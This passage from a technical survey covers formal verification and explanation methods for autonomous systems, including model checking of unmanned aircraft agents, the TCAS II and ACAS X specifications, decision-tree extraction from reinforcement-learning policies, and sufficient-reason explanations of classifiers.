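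Proving properties of an agent's beliefs corresponds to how people judge a pilot. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that a car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding seems the only way to avoid an accident. These cases call for different responses, but a property that mentions only speed cannot distinguish them. The weakness of proofs about beliefs is that an agent that wrongly believes the landing site is clear can satisfy □B¬bad and still land on someone.

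### Three Rules of the Air

The natural specification for a program that replaces a pilot is the set of rules pilots must follow. In Britain these were the Rules of the Air, about 15,000 words of legal English. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) says that formalizing all of them would be impractical and that some passages can be read in several ways.

In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues started with three rules of the air. They modelled an unmanned aircraft's decision-maker, called the Executive, as a set of if-then rules such as "if an aircraft is approaching head-on, turn right". A sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control sent it messages. The sensor unit and navigation manager produced alerts at arbitrary times, so the model checker had to consider every possible sequence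 of alerts.

| Rule of the Air, shortened | Property |
|---|---|
| When approaching another aircraft head-on, turn right | □(object approaching → direction is right) |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | □(changing heading ∧ near aerodrome ∧ ¬told otherwise ∧ ¬object approaching → direction is not right) |
| Do not taxi without permission | □(taxiing → clearance received) |

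The first two rules can conflict. An aircraft turning near an aerodrome may meet another head-on, and the written rules then require both a left turn and a right turn. The researchers resolved this by adding the condition "no object approaching" to the second property, which is sensible but not specified in the English rules.

SPIN, a widely used model checker, confirmed all three properties in milliseconds. The team then rewrote the Executive as an agent with 44 plans in Gwendolen, a language for belief-desire-intention agents, and checked it with AJPF. Checking each property then took minutes or hours. AJPF is slower partly because it runs the agent's actual program and examines every step. SPIN examined only a simplified model, so someone would still have to show that the real software matched it.

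To see whether the check could find a realistic mistake, they removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation. Without that priority, the aircraft would begin turning right to avoid another aircraft and then turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when it checked the first property. One planted fault is little evidence of how many others the method would find, but a reader could easily miss this kind because each response is correct by itself.

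They also gave the agent a better way of avoiding collisions. If an approaching aircraft drops its left wing, its pilot probably intends to turn left, and turning right would steer the agent into its path. The improved agent turns left, which violates the first property. The researchers replaced that property with three, one for each possible intention of the other pilot (left, right or unknown), and proved those. They argued that a competent human pilot would also break the written rule in this situation. They may well be right, but the proof can't support this because they changed the property to fit the behaviour.

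### Twenty-three properties and a fuel reading

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, a later study by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, uses a more complete aircraft. The Executive agent directs a simulated flight through eleven phases, from waiting at the ramp to taxiing at the destination, while a flight control system handles the steering and a planner handles the routes. The agent queries seven subsystems in turn, including the fuel sensors, the collision sensor and air traffic control. This prevents the subsystems from flooding it with messages and reduces the number of states to check.

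The study lists 23 properties. Some come from the Rules of the Air, and many come from interviews with experts about airmanship, which is unwritten good practice. A few seem too obvious to mention to a person. For example, the aircraft should stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete, but a program might not do this unless someone makes it a requirement.

Turning the English requirements into logic left a lot out. Three different requirements (turn right when approaching head-on, take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and do not fly dangerously close to other aircraft) all became the same formula. It states that whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe it is in the "emergency avoid" phase. The formula doesn't mention turning right. The researchers assume that the planner will choose a route to the right, that the sensor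 will detect the intruder and that the control system will follow the route. The word "eventually" sets no deadline, so on its own the formula would allow the Executive to respond too late.

These are reasonable simplifications for a demonstration, and the study states its assumptions beside each property. But a regulator who read only that the aircraft had been proved to obey the rule on head-on encounters would be misled. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which also recommends combining Gwendolen and AJPF, suggests translating the formal properties back into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can check them against the requirements. In this case, a pilot reading the translation would probably ask why it doesn't mention a right turn.

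The most persuasive result came from checking that whenever the Executive stores a fuel reading, it eventually deletes it. Otherwise, it may hold two readings and use the wrong one. AJPF found that this property was false. When the researchers reran the check with more detailed output, they found a leftover reading at the end of the flight. The program stored a new reading at three points but deleted readings at only two. The researchers added one deletion and repeated the check.

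| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Property violated | Property holds |
| New states examined | 28 | 365 |
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 1 h 58 min 46 s |

The first check was short because the tool stops at the first violation. Flight simulation had not revealed the fault because the simulated aircraft always had plenty of fuel, so it never mattered which reading the program used. It could have mattered on a flight that arrived with too little fuel to land.

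### Simulation beside proof

Some rules involve distances, such as the one that forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft. The Executive's ordinary environment model did not contain distances, so the researchers could use it to prove only that the Executive responds to an alert from the sensor. To prove something about the distance itself, they built a second model with the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft approaching head-on at the same altitude. They also reduced the agent to the plans it needed to avoid the collision.

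The checker confirmed that the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet apart at all 1,001 sensor ranges tested, from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The researchers then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator at the longest range. The aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model and 820 feet apart in the simulator.

The model was wrong because its aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulated one turned gradually and so took longer to get out of the way. After the researchers added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the model's figure fell to 929 feet. They repeated the check and the property still held. The figure was still optimistic by 109 feet, and they suggested this might be because the model ignored the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn.

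So the first proof was correct, but about a model that overstated the aircraft's safety. The margin happened to be larger than the error. If the rule had required 900 feet, the same check at the longest range would have approved an aircraft that broke the rule in the simulator. Simulation is good at finding this kind of mistake because it includes physical details that the proof omits, but it is poor at finding mistakes like the leftover fuel reading, which depend on a situation nobody has simulated. The two methods are worth using together because they miss different mistakes, although the simulator is also only a model of a real aircraft.

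A more realistic environment model doesn't always make a proof stronger. If the collision sensor sends one yes/no signal, the checker can try both values at every step, which covers everything the agent might do in response. In a model with realistic flight paths, the intruder might never approach head-on, so the checker would never examine how the agent responds to that case. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models, some simple and general, others detailed and narrow.

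### Checking the assumptions during operation

Developers are strongly tempted to make assumptions, because each one reduces the number of states. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a cruise-control agent as an example. The agent receives four yes/no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. That gives 16 combinations for the checker to try each time the agent consults its sensors. If the developers assume that no driver presses both pedals at once, 12 remain.

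Suppose the software crashes if both pedals are pressed. The proof still succeeds because the checker never covers that case, but the software crashes the first time a driver presses both.

Ferrando and colleagues propose using the assumptions twice. The developer writes them in a small special-purpose language, and a compiler translates them into a form that first restricts what the model checker explores and later acts as a runtime monitor, a simple component that watches the system in operation. If the monitor detects that both pedals are down, it reports that the surroundings no longer match the model. This report shows developers during testing that an assumption is wrong, and it can trigger a failsafe in service. Ferrando and colleagues tried the method on the cruise control and on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

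In the running example, a monitor could compare the measured headwind with the limit of 5 metres per second. If the wind exceeded the limit early in the flight, the aircraft could turn back while it still had enough power. If the battery was already low when the monitor gave its warning, even an accurate warning might come too late. So the assumptions need a margin that leaves time to respond, and the failsafe needs its own justification for situations where the main proof no longer applies.

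### The formal specification of TCAS II

TCAS II was a much harder test for researchers. Nancy Leveson and colleagues wrote a formal specification of what the system had to do. They developed a language for the specification, the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML), over several years as they wrote it.

RSML describes the system as a set of states with conditions for moving between them. For example, the specification might treat another aircraft as distant traffic, then as traffic to watch, then as a threat. Each condition is a table. The rows are simple statements, and each column is one combination of true and false that satisfies the condition. NIST uses the same form for its tests. Aviation experts can check a condition one column at a time.

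Heimdahl and Leveson (1996), in *Completeness and consistency in hierarchical state-based requirements*, describe how to analyse such a specification automatically. For each state, the analysis looks at the conditions on all the ways out of it and tests two things:

- **Completeness:** at least one condition is true for every possible input. In logic, the conditions joined by "or" must always be true.
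- **Consistency:** no two conditions can be true together, so the specification never permits two different responses. In logic, each pair joined by "and" must never be true.

ONCOCIN's checker looked for the same faults in its tables, but here the conditions include arithmetic. A small, earlier example from Rushby shows why that matters. A rule base determined a value from a yes/no input and a number. When the input was "no", its rules covered numbers above 20, numbers above 6 and up to 20, and numbers below 6, but not 6 itself. The published analysis took several pages of algebra to find this gap. Rushby typed the conditions into a theorem prover, which could not prove that they covered every case. When he changed "below 6" to "6 or below", the prover showed that they did in a couple of seconds.

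Heimdahl and Leveson's method avoids state-space explosion by examining the conditions directly, without generating the reachable states. As a result, it may report problems in states that the system can't reach. A simple tool may also report false problems because it doesn't account for arithmetic. For example, x − y > 1200 and x ≤ 1200 + y can never both be true, but a tool that treats each comparison as an unrelated yes/no statement will report that they overlap. If there are many false reports, engineers have trouble finding the real faults.

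Newer tools reduce this problem by using SMT solvers, programs that determine whether a formula combining arithmetic with "and", "or" and "not" can be true. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* applies them to tables of if-then requirements in Simulink, a tool commonly used to design control systems. Engineers can run this check before the software exists, when mistakes are cheapest to correct.

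Showing that the specification of TCAS II is complete and consistent would not show that its advice is good. At Überlingen, the rules determined a single response, which was to keep the advice to the second crew unchanged, so checks for completeness and consistency would not have found the fault. To find it, an analyst would have had to state a requirement about the distance between the aircraft and allow for a pilot who does not follow the advice.

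### Safe regions for ACAS X

ACAS X uses a table of numbers, so it has no rules to prove anything about. In research published in 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues, who worked with the system's developers, instead determined for themselves when each piece of advice would be safe. They proved that their answer was correct and compared the table with it.

The model represents an encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. The other aircraft flies in a straight line, and the horizontal closing speed is constant. When the system advises a climb, the pilot accelerates upwards at or above a stated rate until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed, and then climbs at that speed or faster. The event to be avoided is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

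The pilot may climb in infinitely many ways, but only the slowest permitted climb needs to be checked against an aircraft below. If that climb stays more than 100 feet above the other aircraft while they are within 500 feet horizontally, every faster climb does too. The safe region for that advice is the set of positions and speeds for which the slowest climb keeps this separation. The team proved the result with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The proof treats positions and speeds as symbols, so it covers all their values, not just a grid of examples.

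A rough calculation shows how such a region depends on its assumptions. Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and the system advises one to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, to gain 100 feet of separation. If the pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft gains 39 feet in the roughly three seconds it takes to reach that climb rate, and the remaining 61 feet in another 2.4 seconds. It therefore reaches 100 feet of separation about 10.6 seconds after the advice. If the pilot takes eight seconds to respond, this increases to 13.6 seconds. Advice given 12 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally is therefore safe if the pilot responds in five seconds but unsafe if the response takes eight.

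The team compared the safe regions with the advice in a development version of ACAS X and found cases where the two conflicted. Not all of these counterexamples meant that the table was dangerous. In some, the aircraft were already too close for any advice to be safe. In others, the system could still prevent the collision by strengthening or reversing its advice later. The researchers therefore also worked out when advice is safe for the moment and leaves enough time for safe advice to follow. Advice that fails this less strict standard is more worrying, particularly if different advice would have met it.

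This method fits Rushby's distinction closely. The computer-generated table is designed to achieve the desired competence, which means preventing collisions without alerting pilots unnecessarily. The safe regions set a minimum standard, and an engineer can test the table against them without understanding how its numbers were computed. Researchers have since used similar regions to check neural-network versions of the table. Passing the test would not show that ACAS X is a good system, since it might still give safe but unnecessary advice. The proof also assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line, so it does not apply if that aircraft suddenly turns or dives.

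### Do proofs scale as well as rules?

In the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Muehlhauser asked Fisher, who took part in the work on unmanned aircraft, how a system with 100,000 rules would compare with an equally large network of probabilities. Fisher replied that high-level rules remain relatively transparent as they multiply, but that "the proof/analysis mechanisms do not scale so well". He thought that verifying very large agents was likely to be infeasible and that developers should therefore keep the agent as small as possible. He also hoped that a good logical language might reduce 100,000 rules to 1,000 or even 100.

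Fisher may be right that each rule stays readable, particularly if it deals with goals rather than details of control. But the history of TCAS II suggests that a set of readable rules can still be hard to understand as a whole.

There is better evidence that proofs come to require a lot of computation, although it concerns the number of states more than the number of rules. AJPF took two hours to check the Gwendolen agent's 365 states and executed about 1.7 billion program instructions, more than four million for each new state. SPIN took milliseconds because it examined a much simpler description of a similar aircraft. Verification time therefore depends heavily on how much detail each state contains and how many ways the inputs can vary. With a thousand rules about the same four inputs, the running example would still have only 16 input combinations, but one more yes/no input would double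 that number.

Proofs about single rules or conditions can also avoid the search. The grocery proof needed one argument per rule, and Heimdahl and Leveson's analysis never generates the reachable states. These methods handle larger rule bases, but they establish more limited properties or require an analyst to find the right assumptions. Some useful properties are much easier to prove than others, so it is too simple to say that proof does not scale. This does not contradict Fisher's advice to keep the agent small.

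More ambitious properties take more work to verify. Fisher gives the example of a robot that must, with a probability of at least 80%, believe that it has received a request and intend to reply within 30 seconds. This property combines probability, time, belief and intention. Fisher said that such combinations of logics had not been studied in much detail. The requirement to reach home before the battery is empty would also need such a combination if the developers modelled the wind with probabilities instead of a fixed limit.

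Another way to limit the problem is to write fewer rules by hand. Rushby describes two systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. Engineers wrote the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checking program found seven problems, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated faults. A program generated the second system's 75 rules from a model of the power supply. The same checker found no problems, the system correctly diagnosed all 14 faults, and development took half as long. This is only one comparison, and a mistake in the model would have passed into the rules. But reviewers could examine the model, which was easier to understand than the rules generated from it.

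Keeping the agent small also has a drawback. In Webster and colleagues' aircraft, the Executive was small enough to verify because the planner worked out the routes and the control system flew them, and the proof assumed that both did so correctly. If the planner had sent the aircraft left into the path of an oncoming one, the Executive would still have satisfied every property about head-on encounters. The developers would still need other evidence for the planner, and the more decisions they move into such components to make the proof feasible, the more the aircraft's safety depends on that evidence.

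## Explaining and checking learned decision components

Webster and colleagues' proof assumed that the aircraft's planner worked correctly. In many newer systems, the planner is a learned component, whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing by hand. It is usually a neural network, which computes its output from thousands or millions of fitted numbers and has no rules to read. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the lack of rigorous guarantees for such networks a major barrier to using them in safety-critical work. Developers can still give a certifier something to examine. They can extract rules from the network, or train rules instead of a network, and prove properties of those rules. They can also calculate which inputs forced a particular decision and, for small networks, prove properties of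 the network itself.

### From a network to a decision tree

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to each situation. Distillation trains a simpler model, often a decision tree, to copy the policy. A decision tree tests one input at a time until it reaches an action. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule, so the tree is a rule base in which exactly one rule applies in each situation.

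Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely cited method called VIPER. It starts from a trained network:

1. The network controls the simulator, and the program records each situation with the network's action.
2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree controls the simulator. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network would rarely have reached, and the program records what the network would have done in each.
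4. The program adds these records to the earlier ones and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would lose more reward. The weight of a situation s is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the reward the network collects from s onward and min Q(s, a) is the reward if it first takes the worst available action and then continues as usual. If every action leads to about the same reward, the weight is close to zero and the tree loses little by choosing the wrong one. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play perfectly, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967.

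The weights are needed because a policy can agree with a good one at almost every step and still perform badly. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which one policy differs from the best policy only at the step where it had to turn towards the reward, and so earns nothing. Another policy differs at every step but one and earns almost the maximum.

### A counterexample in Pong

The researchers also used a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and the player loses if the paddle misses it at the bottom. The network and the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it both achieved perfect scores. The tree never loses if a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps, because each return is a new start in the upper half. The tree and the ball's motion can be written as linear formulas, so the researchers could use an SMT solver to search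 for a start from which the ball does not return in time.

The solver found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may move back and forth and miss it. The researchers found two repairs, either of which was enough. One added a test at the top of the decision tree that selects a safer action in that region, and the other lengthened the paddle from eight units to nine. After each repair, the solver proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses.

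In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, the tree and the network both earned the full reward, which required only that the pole did not fall too far. But neither was stable, in the sense of always bringing the pole back towards upright. To get a tree that they could prove stable, the researchers had to copy a different controller from control theory.

### The fidelity problem

The losing start in Pong was a fault in the tree. The original network did not lose from that start, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether it loses from some other one. Proofs and counterexamples about an extracted tree apply directly to the deployed system only if the tree replaces the network. Otherwise, whether they carry over to the network depends on fidelity, which is how closely the extracted rules agree with the system they describe.

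Suppose a neural network flies the aircraft in the running example, and its developers extract rules R1 to R4 from it. They prove that these rules never land the aircraft unless someone has reported the site clear. But suppose the network also lands when the link is lost, the battery is low and there is no such report, as R5 would. The extracted rules then match the network in 15 of the 16 situations. The remaining situation arises only when two faults occur at once, so in ordinary flying the rules might match the network more than 99.9% of the time. The proof is correct for the extracted rules but doesn't apply to the network, which can still land on an occupied site.

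Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to measure how much of a proof about a decision tree carries over to the network it was extracted from. In their simulation, five drones move around a 20-by-20 grid, exchange coded messages and capture three targets. They extracted a tree of about 1,800 internal nodes for each drone. The trees matched the networks in 97.9% of sampled situations, but only because the researchers had designed 50 inputs for them, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used the drones' raw observations instead matched in 78.2%.

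They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and checked 18 properties. Sixteen held, including all five safety properties. The probability of a collision during a mission was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The drones missed the targets for capturing everything in time (43.8% against a required 50%) and for dividing up the work.

The researchers then derived a limit on how much worse the networks could be. If a tree and a network differ in a fraction ε of situations and a mission lasts H steps, the network's collision probability is at most

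p + Hε,

where p is the probability for the tree. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the limit is about 4.2, or 420%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, this gives no assurance at all. For the formula to keep the networks below the 1% limit, the trees would have to match them in about 99.997% of situations.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated missions. The collision rate was 0.2%, and the other safety figures they compared were within 0.6 percentage points of those for the trees. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding, which helps explain the small difference. This is good evidence about the networks in that simulation, but it comes from testing rather than proof. If the networks fly the drones, the simulated missions already give the collision rate, and the proof about the trees adds little. Even the result for the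 trees is partly statistical, because the model uses 1,000 sample runs to estimate how neighbouring drones behave. Farooq and Iqbal say they do not claim provably conservative bounds, and they recommend adding a runtime monitor.

Developers can avoid the fidelity problem by using the tree itself as the controller, if it performs well enough. In the harder task of making a simulated two-legged cheetah run, VIPER's tree earned 4% less reward than the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that trees perform poorly when they cannot approximate the network well. Large trees are also hard to review, and the cheetah's tree had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a program can always list the conditions behind a deep tree's action, but people cannot work through the computation by hand. *Interpretable reinforcement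 learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches in stages so that a reviewer can see how each cut affects decisions and performance. Any proof has to be repeated after pruning because the pruned tree is a new policy.

### Training rules directly

If a learning algorithm produces rules directly, there is no network for them to misrepresent. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) did this with genetic fuzzy trees in *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*. A fuzzy rule uses categories that apply by degrees. If a soldier's health is partly "low" and partly "very low", the system blends the outputs of the rules for both. A fuzzy tree connects several small sets of these rules. A genetic algorithm improves the categories and rules by testing a population of candidates, then combining and altering the best.

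The researchers trained a controller for one battle in the game StarCraft II, in which six marines, a medical aircraft and a tank face 16 fast-moving enemies. They divided the controller into small rule sets with 150 rules in total, because a single set covering all ten inputs and four outputs would have needed about 39 million. After 9,000 practice battles, the best controller won the battle, which the marines' side loses under the game's own controls. The researchers then used the model checker JKind to check this controller against four requirements.

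| Requirement | After training | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Give a healthy marine who is not under attack a very low priority for healing | Violated (priority 0.3, limit 0.25) | Changed one rule's output from "low" to "very low" |
| Give a nearly dead enemy a very low priority if another marine is already targeting it | Held | None needed |
| If a tank shot would also hit a weak friendly unit, fire only if it would do very high damage to the enemy | Violated (priority 0.55, limit 0.50) | Lowered the outputs of the rules that rate a shot's safety |
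| Never fire a tank shot that would also hit a friendly unit | Violated in the same case | Adjusted the tank's rules by hand |

After the repairs, JKind proved that each requirement held for every possible input. The counterexamples were easy to use because the researchers could trace the faulty behaviour to particular rules. They fixed the first violation by changing one word, a kind of correction that few developers could make to a neural network.

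The requirements themselves caused two problems. The first was that a system could satisfy some of them by not acting. In a test battle, the controller that met the fourth requirement held its fire while the enemy surrounded a marine, and the human side lost. Similarly, the unmanned aircraft could satisfy its rule about cleared sites by never landing. The second problem was a definition that was too narrow. The third requirement defined a weak unit as one with between 15% and 40% of full health, so the tank in another test battle complied with it even though it killed a marine whose health was below 15%. The requirement was presumably meant to protect the weakest marines too, but the proof covered only units that fit the definition.

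The proofs also cover only the controller. They show that the tank will not fire if its input indicates that a shot would hit a friendly unit, but not that this input is correct. Ernest and colleagues suggest modelling parts of the game as well, which would allow proofs about losses but would be much harder. All three authors worked for Thales, which sells the software they used.

### Calculating a sufficient reason

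Developers who keep the original model can explain its decisions one at a time by finding sufficient reasons, the minimal sets of input values that force a decision. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, define the term formally. Suppose a model τ gives the decision c for the input values v. A set X of inputs is sufficient if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then τ(x) = c.

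It is a sufficient reason if no input can be removed from X without making this false.

If the model can be written in logic, a program can use a solver to find a sufficient reason by deletion. The program starts with every input fixed at its actual value. It then frees one input at a time and uses the solver to check whether the decision can now change. If it can, the program fixes that input again; otherwise, the input stays free. After trying each input once, the program returns the inputs that are still fixed.

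When the unmanned aircraft has lost its link, its battery is low, the site is reported clear and there is no traffic (L, B and C are yes, T is no), R5 fires and the aircraft lands. The trace therefore gives the lost link and the low battery as the explanation. Deletion might proceed as follows.

| Input freed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T | Yes. If traffic is close, the aircraft evades. | T stays fixed |
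| L | No. If the link is up, R2 lands the aircraft instead. | L becomes free |
| B | Yes. If the battery is not low, the aircraft does not land. | B stays fixed |
| C | Yes. If the site is not reported clear and the link is up, R3 sends the aircraft home. | C stays fixed |

The sufficient reason is that there is no traffic, the battery is low and the site is clear. The lost link, which appears in the trace, is not part of it. But if the program had tried C before L, it would have freed C, because R5 lands the aircraft whatever the report says. L would then have had to stay fixed. The decision therefore has two sufficient reasons:

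- T no, B yes, L yes
- T no, B yes, C yes

Both sufficient reasons are correct, but a reviewer would react to them very differently. The one with C suggests that the aircraft lands because the site is clear. The one with L means that it would have landed even if nobody had reported the site clear. Seeing this reason would let a reviewer find the doubtful landing while examining a safe one. A program that returns only one sufficient reason may leave out the one with L, depending on the order in which it tries the inputs, so a reviewer should ask for all of them.

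The same method can answer "why not?" questions. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that could change the decision if their values were different. The contrastive explanations for this landing are T alone, B alone, and L together with C. A contrastive explanation always shares at least one input with every sufficient reason, and Yu and colleagues use this to calculate one kind of explanation from the other.

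### Impossible inputs

A solver considers every combination of inputs, including those that never occur, which can make explanations longer than necessary. Cooper and Amgoud show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* that this can also make some explanations redundant. If a model gives the same decision for all women, then being pregnant is a sufficient reason for that decision, but it is redundant because being a woman is already sufficient.

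Yu and colleagues extracted rules about the inputs from the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the person is married", and had the solver ignore cases that broke them. This reduced the average size of the smallest sufficient reason from 7.5 inputs to 3.7 for one kind of rule-based model trained on census data. The extracted rules were more than 99% accurate on new data, which is good enough for many purposes, but in an autonomous system the remaining cases may include faulty sensors and other unusual events that a certifier particularly wants to know about. An explanation that relies on such rules should list them, and Yu and colleagues provide a way to identify which ones it used.

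### Which models are easy to explain

To test whether a set of inputs is sufficient for a decision tree's decision, a program checks every path that ends in a different decision. The set is sufficient if the fixed inputs rule out all of those paths. This test takes time roughly proportional to the size of the tree.

Cooper and Amgoud report that, for classifiers in general, testing whether a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete. One counterexample shows that a set is not sufficient, but there may be no quick way to show that no counterexample exists. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) summarizes known results on finding one sufficient reason.

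| Model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decision trees | Efficient |
| Naive Bayes classifiers, which combine separate probabilities for each input | Efficient |
| Decision lists, which are if-then rules in a fixed order | Intractable in the worst case, but often quick in practice |
| Random forests, in which many trees vote | Intractable in the worst case, but often quick in practice |

The aircraft's rules form a decision list, and the unwritten conditions in such a list make it harder to explain than a tree in the worst case. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) similarly find that some explanations are harder to compute for unordered sets of rules than for trees. They conclude that some kinds of explanation can require too much computation even when a model's structure is fully visible.

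A short explanation that holds 99% of the time may be more useful than a long one that always holds, but allowing exceptions generally makes the problem harder, because the program has to count them instead of looking for just one. According to Koriche and colleagues, finding the most accurate explanation of a limited size is intractable even for a decision tree.

The worst-case computing time matters less for small models. Yu and colleagues computed an explanation in 2 milliseconds on average for a decision list, and in about 200 milliseconds for a small neural network whose weights were restricted to two values. The networks used to interpret camera images are far larger.

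### When quick explanations are wrong

Most widely used explanation tools do not prove that their explanations are correct. LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to a decision by changing the inputs and observing the output. Anchor samples similar inputs to find an if-then rule whose conditions nearly always lead to the same decision. These tools work with any model because they need only its inputs and outputs.

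Yu and colleagues used a solver to check whether the inputs that these tools selected were sufficient for the decision. They averaged the results over 62 versions of 24 public datasets. The first figure in each cell comes from checks that allowed every combination of inputs, and the second from checks that excluded combinations that break the rules extracted from the data.

| Tool | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Simplified neural networks |
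|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6%, 31% | 38%, 61% | 8%, 48% |
| SHAP | 49%, 92% | 73%, 94% | 59%, 95% |
| Anchor | 24%, 74% | 14%, 73% | 7%, 70% |

The second figures are fairer because they exclude counterexamples that could never occur. Even so, between a quarter and a third of Anchor's rules had a realistic exception. The test is harder on LIME and SHAP, which give every input a weight and do not claim that any set of inputs is sufficient for the decision. For these methods, the researchers tested the set of all inputs whose weights supported the decision. The low scores show that a certifier should not read "these inputs explain the decision" as "these inputs guarantee it", but they do not show that the weights are useless.

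### ComXAI: explaining the model or the data?

NIST's prototype ComXAI searches for combinations of input values that occur in an object and are absent or rare among objects outside its class. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020), in *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI*, based it on a technique for locating software faults, which searches for combinations of inputs that occur in failed tests but not in successful ones.

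In one example, ComXAI explains why a program classified a tortoise as a reptile. A database describes the tortoise and many other animals by 16 features. No single feature is distinctive, since 55% of the non-reptiles also have no hair and 79% have no feathers. Pairs of features are more distinctive, but 2% of the non-reptiles are both toothless and four-legged. ComXAI's explanation consists of combinations of three features that occur in no other class, such as "not aquatic, toothless and four-legged" and "egg-laying, not aquatic and four-legged".

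Both combinations are distinctive only within that database. An echidna is a toothless, four-legged mammal that lives on land and lays eggs, so adding one would mean neither combination was distinctive.

More importantly, ComXAI never runs the model whose decision it explains. If one model recognized the tortoise by its legs and teeth, and another by the sandy background of its photograph, ComXAI would give the same explanation for both. It therefore explains why "reptile" is a reasonable answer for this animal, given the data, but not why the model gave that answer. That can help a user decide whether to accept the answer, but a certifier who wants to know how the model will behave on other inputs needs evidence from the model itself.

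Suppose the database in the running example contained all sixteen situations with the aircraft's actual decision in each. For the landing with a lost link, a low battery, a clear site and no traffic, the smallest combinations that never occur without a landing would be exactly the two sufficient reasons. If the database instead came from flight logs that contained no close traffic, ComXAI would report that a low battery and a clear site are enough for a landing, which is false when traffic is close. So ComXAI can find sufficient reasons if the data are complete and the labels come from the model, but with incomplete data its explanations may leave out necessary conditions.

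A related method, described in *A Combinatorial Approach to Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021), does run the model. Three of ComXAI's developers co-wrote the paper. The method divides an image into up to about 25 segments, blacks out different combinations, and runs the classifier on each altered image to find a small set of segments whose removal changes the answer. It found such a set for 44 of 50 images, usually consisting of one or two segments. This is direct evidence about the model, but a blacked-out patch is itself an unusual input and may affect the answer in ways that the object's absence would not.

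ComXAI's approach is better suited to questions about the data. *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso and colleagues, 2026) uses distinctive combinations to study how the choice of training and validation data affects a model, and to decide which inputs to remove. For removing inputs, the method performed about as well as a standard statistical technique and was easier to explain.

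### Proving properties of the network itself

A proof about the network itself avoids the fidelity problem. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its lookup table exceeded two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn.

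In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver for networks of this kind, and used it to check ten properties. One was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Each network has 300 internal units, which either pass on their input or output zero. If we fix which units pass on their input, the network becomes a linear formula. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, so a solver has to rule out large groups of them at once. Reluplex proved several of the properties and found inputs that violated others.

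At the time, decision trees were much easier to verify than neural networks. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs in Pong could shift before the chosen action changed. This took less than three seconds per situation for their tree. For a neural network, Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on each of four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

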